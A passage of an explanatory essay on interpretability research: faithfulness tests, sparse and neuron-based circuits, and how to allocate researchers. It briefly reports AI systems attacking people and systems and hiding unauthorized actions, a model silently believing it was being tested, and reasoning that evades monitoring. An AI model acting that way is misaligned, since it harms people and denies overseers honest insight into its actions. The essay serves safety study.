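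The score also depends on how much damage the ablation does. If a cruder ablation had raised the loss to 11.0, the same explanation would have recovered 95%, even though nobody would have understood the network any better. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that scores for circuits can also change considerably with small details of the ablation.

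### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Researchers who have found a circuit want to know whether it can perform the task without the rest of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behavior on the task unchanged. Before that, researchers often judged automatic circuit-finding methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones found by hand, but a circuit can have high overlap and still be missing an essential piece.

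The usual test is mean ablation, which freezes every component outside the circuit at its average activity. The test's difficulty depends on which texts researchers use for the average. Suppose the task is to choose between two names. If researchers average over prompts for that task, the frozen components still carry whatever those prompts have in common, including the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. Averaging over all kinds of text removes this information, which makes the test harder.

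Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter. It makes two demands of an explanation:

- If the explanation treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
- If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, researchers must be able to give it any value that it takes on other texts.

The second demand is harder to meet than mean ablation, as an example with two components outside a circuit shows. On any given text, one component adds 5 to some quantity and the other subtracts 5, so they always cancel. Which one adds varies between texts, and each averages zero. Mean ablation sets both to zero, and the circuit passes. Causal scrubbing takes their values from different texts, so the two may now add up to 10 or −10 and disrupt the model. The model depends on the two canceling, so the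 explanation that treated them as irrelevant was wrong.

Leo Gao wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao thinks this is a good way to track progress, since the field is nowhere near running out of harder tests. But Gao also wants the field to reward rigor more, because someone who adopts a stricter test may do a lot of extra work for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

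An explanation of a model can be mostly right and still score zero, because a few mistakes can ruin its performance on a demanding test. But such an explanation is a poor basis for guaranteeing that the model has no hidden dangers.

### From indirect objects to sparse models

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known early circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The model detects which name has appeared twice, suppresses it, and copies the other. This simple behavior uses more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The researchers did not try to explain the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

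In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, reported much smaller circuits. The team trained new models on Python code instead of analyzing an existing one, and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

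The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

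In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces two signals, one that detects any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The table compares this circuit with the one from 2022.

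| | Indirect objects (2022) | Closing quotes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, which already existed | New sparse model |
| Circuit | More than two dozen attention heads | 12 nodes and 9 connections |
| Not explained | MLP layers | Nothing needed for the task |
| Averages for ablation | Prompts for the task | General training text |
| Computing cost | No new training | 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of equal ability |

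Closing quotes is easier than finding an indirect object, so the table overstates the progress. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string may be a fairer comparison, because it also has to retrieve something from earlier in the text. That circuit uses seven attention channels, but Gao and colleagues call their account of it partial.

They tested their explanation of another circuit by using it to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray open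 bracket in a comment above the list.

Even so, that description left out 59 attention channels and neurons that the researchers considered redundant. They also chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation rarely makes a circuit look much better than it is, because freezing important components should usually hurt performance. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, from February 2026, reproduced the main results but gave evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes.

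The larger limitation is that the method requires training new sparse models and doesn't directly explain existing ones. Computer chips process scattered nonzero weights less efficiently than dense blocks of numbers, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In a preliminary test on a four-layer model, they edited the quote signal in the sparse model, translated the edit, and made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A second such edit had a weaker effect.

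A plain-language post with the same title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models remain uninterpreted. The team's long-term aim is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Such a model might show researchers what to look for in more capable systems, even ones not trained to be sparse.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

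A collection of circuits for chosen tasks doesn't show how much of a whole model people could explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by examining weights one at a time. An automated system looked for a short description of the contexts in which a weight affects the model's predictions, then checked the description on held-out text. It succeeded for up to 20–30% of nonzero weights with a large effect in sparse models and 0–3% of such weights in dense models.

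The difference between the two kinds of model is impressive, but most of the important weights in the sparse models still had no description. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable but can make the totals misleading. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a person who understood none of the nonzero weights could still claim to understand 99.9% of the model.

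*Sparse Transformer* (2026) extended the approach from code to ordinary language. In its main example, a hungry character in a story looks for something to do, and the model predicts "eat". Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further examples, the researchers found circuits of at most 50 neurons that reproduced at least 95% of the model's behavior, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains only one prediction, so we can infer little from these figures about how many circuits would be needed to explain everything the model does.

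### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which produced the Dallas circuit, gives up some rigor so that it can work on commercial models. It replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a stand-in network whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. Researchers trace the connections between features for one prompt at a time, because the connections are too noisy to interpret across prompts in general. The original version took the attention patterns as given, so it did not explain why the model attended where it did. Later work by the same group has explained some of these patterns.

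A stand-in can produce the same outputs as the original network by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many different algorithms can do with identical results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated the problem in 2026 on a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The network reached its answer in several steps, but the transcoder replaced them with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answer.

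In the Dallas example, a transcoder that failed this way would connect Dallas directly to Austin even if the model had represented Texas as an intermediate step. The published circuit includes Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues confirmed its role by intervening on the original model, so the finding is fairly safe. The risk is greater when a traced circuit looks short and nobody has tested it. Someone checking whether a model reasoned about deceiving its users could see a harmless shortcut and miss the reasoning.

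Researchers can also trace circuits through the model's own neurons. They had mostly avoided this because they expected the circuits to be huge and unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the research lab Transluce found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*. If neurons give equally sparse circuits, the case for a learned dictionary has to rest on its features being easier to understand.

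### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition, the approach that Sharkey favors, breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. In recent versions, researchers write each weight matrix *W* as a sum

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each term reads one direction *v* from its input and writes one direction *u* to its output. Training pushes the terms to add up to the original matrix, and also pushes them to be separable enough that most can be removed on any one text without changing the model's output. The terms that remain are candidates for separate mechanisms. Because they come from the model's own weights, they are less likely than a transcoder to introduce an algorithm different from the model's, though the division into terms could still be misleading.

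Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that a recent version of the method, called VPD, found fewer active terms in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If those layers used superposition to pack in many more mechanisms than they had neurons, one would expect more active terms than neurons. Linsefors does expect superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, because it is more needed there and using it everywhere would create too much interference.

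### Obstacles to a complete account

When Google DeepMind explained its change of direction, it listed reasons to think near-complete reverse engineering is still far off. One is that sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a substantial reconstruction error, which shows no sign of going away. Nobody knows how to interpret this error. It could be noise, or it could contain the computation a safety researcher most needs to see, and researchers cannot tell which from a better average score.

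Another problem is self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others may partly take over its job, as happened in the indirect-object circuit when Wang's team removed the heads that copy the name. Suppose a head normally adds 7 points to the correct answer's score. If another head supplies 6 of those points once the first is disabled, the score falls by only 1, and the first head looks unimportant. Self-repair therefore undermines ablation, the practice of disabling components to see what changes, which is the basis of nearly every test of a circuit. Researchers can disable both heads at once if they suspect that one backs up the other, but the number of combinations to try grows very quickly as they consider more heads.

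DeepMind also cites superposition as an obstacle, especially when a concept is spread over several layers so that no single layer contains it. Models are also harder to explain now that people use them as agents. An agent may write thousands of tokens, run programs and read the results, and each token it samples affects everything it does next. A complete explanation of how the model chose one token would cover only a tiny part of that process. The team sees progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that this approach will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

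These obstacles don't affect every approach equally. Sparse models avoid reconstruction error because researchers read the model itself, but these models require more computing power. If the neurons of ordinary models were also readable, researchers could avoid the error without the extra computing power.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that neural networks are largely clean. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence that neurons were unreadable. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and argues that he and much of the field misread that evidence.

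The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding and that researchers should learn a better one, which led to the heavy investment in sparse autoencoders. But a neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes. For example, a network might represent two concepts with two neurons, using the sum of their activity for one and the difference for the other. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

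The direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing the feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network wasn't storing the feature. He never saw another circuit like it, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

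Cammarata also trained new versions of the classifier. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but 99–100% became easy to interpret when he used architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories. A small model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together whenever they run short of neurons, which would have made the smallest versions the hardest to read.

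In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, since the same neuron can represent one thing when positive and another when negative. He contrasts these estimates with two results from 2023. Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

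He and his colleagues study the network directly. They look at what activates a neuron, trace its connections, watch it change during training, and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. Most neurons that still seem to have several functions show what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

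Cammarata warns readers not to take the percentages too precisely. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Grouping these together is reasonable, but a determined reader could find a theme in many lists of texts. Part of the improvement since 2023 may also come from better tools, which could reveal real order or just make plausible themes easier to find.

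### Testing the neurons

Descriptions that predict something new are better evidence than a rating. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay. They studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

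AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron under study. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a rough description of a neuron for Colorado is enough to pick out the text that activates it. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong description.

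The 73% figure applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to have most of the effect. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions. To explain a whole model this way, researchers would have to simulate a great many neurons at once, and the errors could add up, as they do in proofs about small models.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the result about weak neurons holds elsewhere. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma also has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose sharply.

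| Family | Model size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues used also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai included an always-active expert that the Goodfire team had left untouched. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

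These numbers are consistent with Cammarata's main claim, since a neuron can have a single clear job whether or not the model needs many others at the same time. But nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for a single token, even with an accurate label on each one, so understanding each neuron isn't enough to understand the computation. Researchers still have to find the few neurons that matter for a particular question, or summarize what the rest do together, and either step can introduce the kind of error they hoped to avoid by reading the model directly.

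Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Cammarata by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, which otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

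Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

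All of this evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, and recalled that the field originally hoped to explain unexpected behavior in new situations and anticipate problems before they appeared. A neuron's description summarizes the texts that researchers have tried, so it may be accurate on all of them and still be little help in predicting what the neuron will do on an input unlike any of them.

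### What the essay means for early case studies

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, one misread circuit helped persuade much of the field that it could not study networks directly. The mistake lasted about seven years, though researchers could have tested the idea at the time by checking whether any later neuron used the supposed hidden car. This is a good reason to be cautious about other early circuits that rest on one or two striking examples, particularly if nobody has shown that the rest of the network uses them.

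The error does not discredit every early finding. The cat-and-car neuron did respond to cats and cars, and when Cammarata retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are still messy. The researchers described what they saw accurately but explained it wrongly. Superposition also has support that does not depend on InceptionV1. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained toy networks that stored more features than they had neurons, which shows that superposition can happen but not how common it is in large models.

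Vaintrob had cited the evidence that models represent more things than they have dimensions as proof that interpretability was making progress. The claim about dimensions may still hold for the residual stream, but it now looks doubtful for MLP neurons. One of the people who first made the claim revised it after the same kind of open-ended study. However, Cammarata's account also relies heavily on case studies and on judgments about which jobs are related. The study by inneratom-ai did not test those judgments, but its authors plan to check the 90% figure next by labeling neurons themselves.

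## How to divide researchers between exploration and task-driven work

Even if all three replies are correct, too many researchers could still be exploring. The replies are about what exploratory work can achieve, but how many people should do it also depends on how many already do and what one more would add.

### The next researcher

A team at Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity-driven basic science is valuable, but expects interpretability to have more of it than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. Given researchers' personalities and incentives, the team thinks the next person should probably move toward task-driven work. Similarly, a town with a hundred teachers and no firefighters should hire a firefighter next, however highly it values education. The team's advice would no longer apply if enough people followed it, and the team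 looks forward to a time when its approach is no longer neglected.

Orgad and colleagues describe some incentives that favor exploration. Conferences accept interpretability papers that present a new method with no application, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method usually has to improve on an established benchmark. A student who needs publications may therefore do exploratory work without especially enjoying it.

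Researchers' enjoyment of exploration is poor evidence by itself that a field has too many explorers. People often enjoy what they are good at, and the DeepMind team grants that satisfying work can make researchers considerably more productive. Showing that there are too many would require comparing what the newest explorers achieve with what they would have achieved on tasks, and nobody seems to have tried this.

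It is hard to count how many researchers already do exploratory work. The DeepMind team says it is fair to question whether full reverse engineering is overcrowded, and admits "we find it pretty hard to tell". Its impression is that most of the field favors curiosity-driven basic science. But full reverse engineering is a narrower activity, and the team finds it harder to say how many people practice it than how often they discuss it. Many projects, including the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could also be classed as either exploratory or task-driven. Segerie's figures for student projects don't help, because they show how many newcomers chose interpretability, not which kind of work they did.

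Even the size of the field is uncertain. In Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, founder Eric Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, and he argues from this number for many more researchers. The DeepMind team could agree, since a field can have too few researchers and also divide them badly.

### The case for a reserved share

The DeepMind team thinks rare successes may account for most of the value of basic science. If so, a field that drops every project without early results will lose most of the value of exploration. The usual remedy is to reserve a share of researchers for long shots and judge those projects as a group, since nearly all of them will fail.

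The incentives that Orgad and colleagues describe may not produce this kind of exploration. They reward a new method that someone can finish and publish, which is safer than spending years on a problem that everyone who tries will probably fail to solve. The field could therefore have too many people exploring and too few taking the risks that justify reserving a share for exploration.

DeepMind's time limits are flexible. The team is happy for someone to spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem, then two weeks on another. It would allow longer for work such as designing new architectures, where results take more time. It still thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too early. Neither the team nor Orgad and colleagues propose a figure for the share of the field that should explore.

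### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show what a figure for the split would depend on. Suppose an exploratory project has a 1% chance of a payoff worth 300, and a task-driven project of the same cost has a 50% chance of a payoff worth 4. The exploratory project is then worth 3 on average and the task-driven one 2. If half of the exploratory payoffs arrive too late to be useful, the exploratory project's average falls to 1.5, below the task-driven one. The table shows the effect of this and some other changes.

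| Change to the invented example | Exploratory | Task-driven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Half the exploratory payoffs arrive too late | 1.5 | 2 |
| Exploration succeeds 0.5% of the time | 1.5 | 2 |
| Another team is already working on the same task | 3 | 1 |
| Another team is on the task, and half the exploratory payoffs arrive too late | 1.5 | 1 |

A second team adds just 1 because it helps only if it succeeds and the first team fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Task-driven work can therefore also become overcrowded, particularly if everyone chooses the same few benchmarks.

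The two kinds of project have equal expected value when exploration succeeds about 0.67% of the time, and researchers could hardly distinguish that rate from 1% by experience. A hundred independent projects would produce no successes 37% of the time if each had a 1% chance, and 51% of the time if each had a 0.67% chance. A field with 150 full-time researchers might need many years to learn which rate was closer, even if it recorded its failures, and by then the rate would probably have changed. The size of the payoff is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is worth 150 instead of 300 will reach the opposite conclusion from the same record.

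These averages also leave out differences between researchers. The DeepMind team thinks that exploration takes more judgment than task-driven work, and often advises people early in their careers to adopt a tentative task, explore around it for a few days, and then reconsider it. Suppose 50 researchers have a 1% chance of success when they explore, and another 50, who have less experience or worse access to models, have a 0.5% chance. If all 100 explore, their projects are worth 2.25 on average, which is still more than the 2 they would get from task-driven work. But projects by the second 50 are worth only 1.5 on average, so those researchers would do more good on tasks, even though exploration has the higher average value across the whole group.

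Attitudes to risk also matter. A hundred task-driven projects, each on a different task, would almost certainly produce a total near 200. A hundred exploratory projects would produce 300 on average, but more than a third of the time they would leave the field with nothing. Someone who mainly wants to avoid having nothing when powerful AI arrives could reasonably accept the lower average.

### How timelines enter

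In the example, exploration stays ahead as long as more than two thirds of its payoffs arrive in time. That depends on how long discoveries take to become useful and on when powerful AI arrives. In December 2025 the DeepMind team gave particular weight to the possibility that powerful AI would arrive within two to five years, and one of those years has now passed. The team emphasized an early arrival because it thought this was the most important case to influence, and because it expected today's models to be better stand-ins for the dangerous ones in that case.

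The first of these reasons can change the answer even for someone who thinks an early arrival is fairly unlikely. Suppose there is a one in four chance that powerful AI arrives before any exploratory payoff does, while task-driven payoffs always arrive in time. Exploration is then worth three quarters of 3, or 2.25, which is still more than the 2 for task-driven work. Now suppose useful research is worth three times as much if AI arrives early, because people will have had less time to prepare in other ways. Exploration stays at 2.25, since it contributes nothing if AI arrives early. Task-driven work rises to 3, and half of that value comes from the early-arrival case.

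Another reason longer timelines count against task-driven work is that a tool built for today's models may not work on very different successors. The DeepMind team concedes that basic science looks more sensible to someone who expects such a change. But it adds that nobody knows which basic findings will carry over either, and suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Its example is superposition, which looks like a riskier choice after Cammarata's reinterpretation of the early evidence.

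Exploration may also pay off sooner in interpretability than assumed, since the field's clearest successes so far found a use within about a year. The team's case doesn't rest entirely on timelines. It says it would want tight feedback even if powerful AI were twenty years away, because it expects people to progress faster when they can tell whether they are making progress, a reason that concerns the 1% in the example rather than the delay.

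### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the leading advocate of understanding networks fully. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. It now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for tools that monitor activations directly has become more urgent. Defenders of deeper methods had predicted that simple methods would weaken in this way, but Anthropic has responded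 by doing more applied work.

The other pressing need is for investigators. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to find out what caused these incidents and explain them publicly, and the cause often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) illustrates this work. It describes a tool that translates a model's activations into natural language, which Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the translations can contain fabricated details, the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

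The team still does some basic science. It studies how models think, including at levels of description broader than individual components, and how training generalizes, meaning how what a model learns in one situation affects its behavior in others. Both subjects clearly bear on safety, since Anthropic wants to predict how its training will shape future models. A researcher could study either one out of curiosity and satisfy most of DeepMind's conditions for an exploratory project.

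Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, combined exploration with task-driven work in their posts on neurons. In one of their safety experiments, they tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. Someone who looked only at the model's answers could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

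### Goodfire and the actionability criterion

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has bet more heavily on basic science. Ho describes its aim as "explaining, debugging, and intentionally designing" the most capable models. Its researchers want to see how a model's representations form, trace a fault to its cause, and make a precise repair. As an example of what is missing, Ho recalls that before OpenAI released the overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, its expert testers thought the model felt wrong. Better tools might have let them trace that impression to a specific change in the model.

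Ho compares interpretability tools to the microscope, which is useful for diagnosis but mattered more for the biology it made possible. He admits that success is not guaranteed and argues that the most important science happens where results are uncertain. Goodfire has a partial safeguard against self-deception because it also studies scientific models, whose training data come from the physical world. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model. They could compare that result with the tree biologists already had, but nobody has an independent map of the concepts in a language model.

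Orgad and colleagues propose a criterion for the whole field. They call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights that guide decisions outside interpretability, and they count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They then rate a piece of work on two scales:

- Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and a procedure with implementation details scores high.
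- Validation is how good the evidence is that the action helps. An untested suggestion scores low.

Work can do well on one scale and badly on the other, as when researchers give detailed instructions for checking a scientific model but never try them. The 2022 work on the circuit for indirect objects scores low on both because it recommended no action. Orgad and colleagues still call such exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward". They want researchers to name the problem that a question might eventually help solve and the people who could act on the answer, but they do not require every project to have a practical result. They count it as success if the resulting action beats standard baselines such as prompting.

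The requirement that people would have decided differently without the insight is stricter than it may look, because it excludes a circuit that leads engineers to a repair they were about to make anyway. The requirement is also hard to apply to early work, because nobody can say what later researchers would have done without an idea they had absorbed years before. It is therefore more useful for judging finished applications than for deciding how many researchers should explore.

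### Why these choices are weak evidence

Anthropic's shift is weak evidence that pursuing full understanding was a mistake, because the needs that Lindsey describes would have drawn people away from the long-term program even if it had been going well. Similarly, a hospital that moves staff to the emergency room during an epidemic has not concluded that its cancer research was unsound. DeepMind's decision is somewhat better evidence, because its team cited disappointing results as well as new opportunities.

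Each organization also chose what suited its circumstances. Anthropic can examine models that outsiders can't, and it has to explain its own models' misconduct. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about the science. The DeepMind team says it has plenty of autonomy and did not change direction to prove its usefulness to Google. That may well be true, but people who work beside a commercial model's developers still tend to notice its practical problems first.

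The organizations also didn't reach their views independently, so together they provide less than twice the evidence of one. Lindsey and several Anthropic colleagues commented on drafts of DeepMind's framework. Bau did too, and later defended curiosity-driven research against it.

The choices are some evidence about feasibility. Anthropic's researchers have seen unpublished results and had strong reasons to continue a program they had spent years on. They probably would not have changed their priorities if they had expected to understand a commercial model fully within a year or two. But their choices are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible in the long run, or whether a university group should pursue it.

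### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Much of the argument about allocation assumes that researchers' time is scarce. AI agents that run experiments could change this, and Cammarata wants to test explanations of neurons "at agentic scale". If an exploratory project takes a tenth as much of researchers' time, a field can try ten times as many projects that are unlikely to succeed. But agents also save time on task-driven work, and they may help it more, because an agent can keep improving a method without supervision if it has a score to improve. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their activation translator and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

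In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on work closer to basic science. They took six published circuit analyses, including two of the indirect-object task, and told the agent which components belonged to each circuit. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component did. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its ideas based on the results, using about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers.

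The agent appeared competitive with human experts, though it did not consistently match them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass also appeared competitive. Being able to design experiments brought no consistent benefit on this test.

Flaws in the test may partly explain this result. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues, so better experiments would hardly raise its score in those cases. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component of a small model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent could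 have lost points for questioning the earlier description.

Comparison with published answers is least useful for real exploration, where there is no answer yet. Haklay and colleagues suggest checking instead whether components with the same described function can replace one another inside the model. Descriptions can also be tested by using them to predict activity, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. Neither approach tests whether an agent can choose a question worth asking, and in these studies people had already chosen the questions. Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, much weaker than those available now, so its limits are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

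*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of 30 finished interpretability projects. In ten, agents tried to replicate published work, and in another ten, they pursued open-ended questions, such as which circuits detect sarcasm. People wrote the remaining ten. A separate agent checked each project by reading the report, running the code and trying to repeat the results. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

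Those figures make the research sound worse than it was. A project failed if it missed one item on a long checklist, and it passed only if the checking agent approved it in all three attempts. Many of the failures were missing software packages or code that crashed, and the research agents often fixed such errors a few steps later. Human projects had similar problems. Other failures were more serious. In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, and the repeat gave 0.72. The new figure was better, but the difference showed that the agent had calculated the original on only some of the examples.

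The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, along with 51 that they had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project, so a larger panel might have missed fewer. Still, they spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each project, which would be impractical for thousands of agent-written reports. When Bai and colleagues tried checkers that could not run the code, agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, so having a language model read the reports is not an adequate substitute.

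Checking matters more as exploration gets easier. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that agents produce 1,000 exploratory findings and 1% of them are valuable. A check that accepts 90% of the valuable findings and 5% of the others will pass 9 valuable findings and about 50 worthless ones. People would then have to sort through them all, and could easily spend years building on the wrong ones. If the check accepted only 0.5% of the others, about 5 worthless findings would pass with the 9 valuable ones. A field with plenty of agents might therefore gain more from a person who can design a stricter check than from one more explorer.
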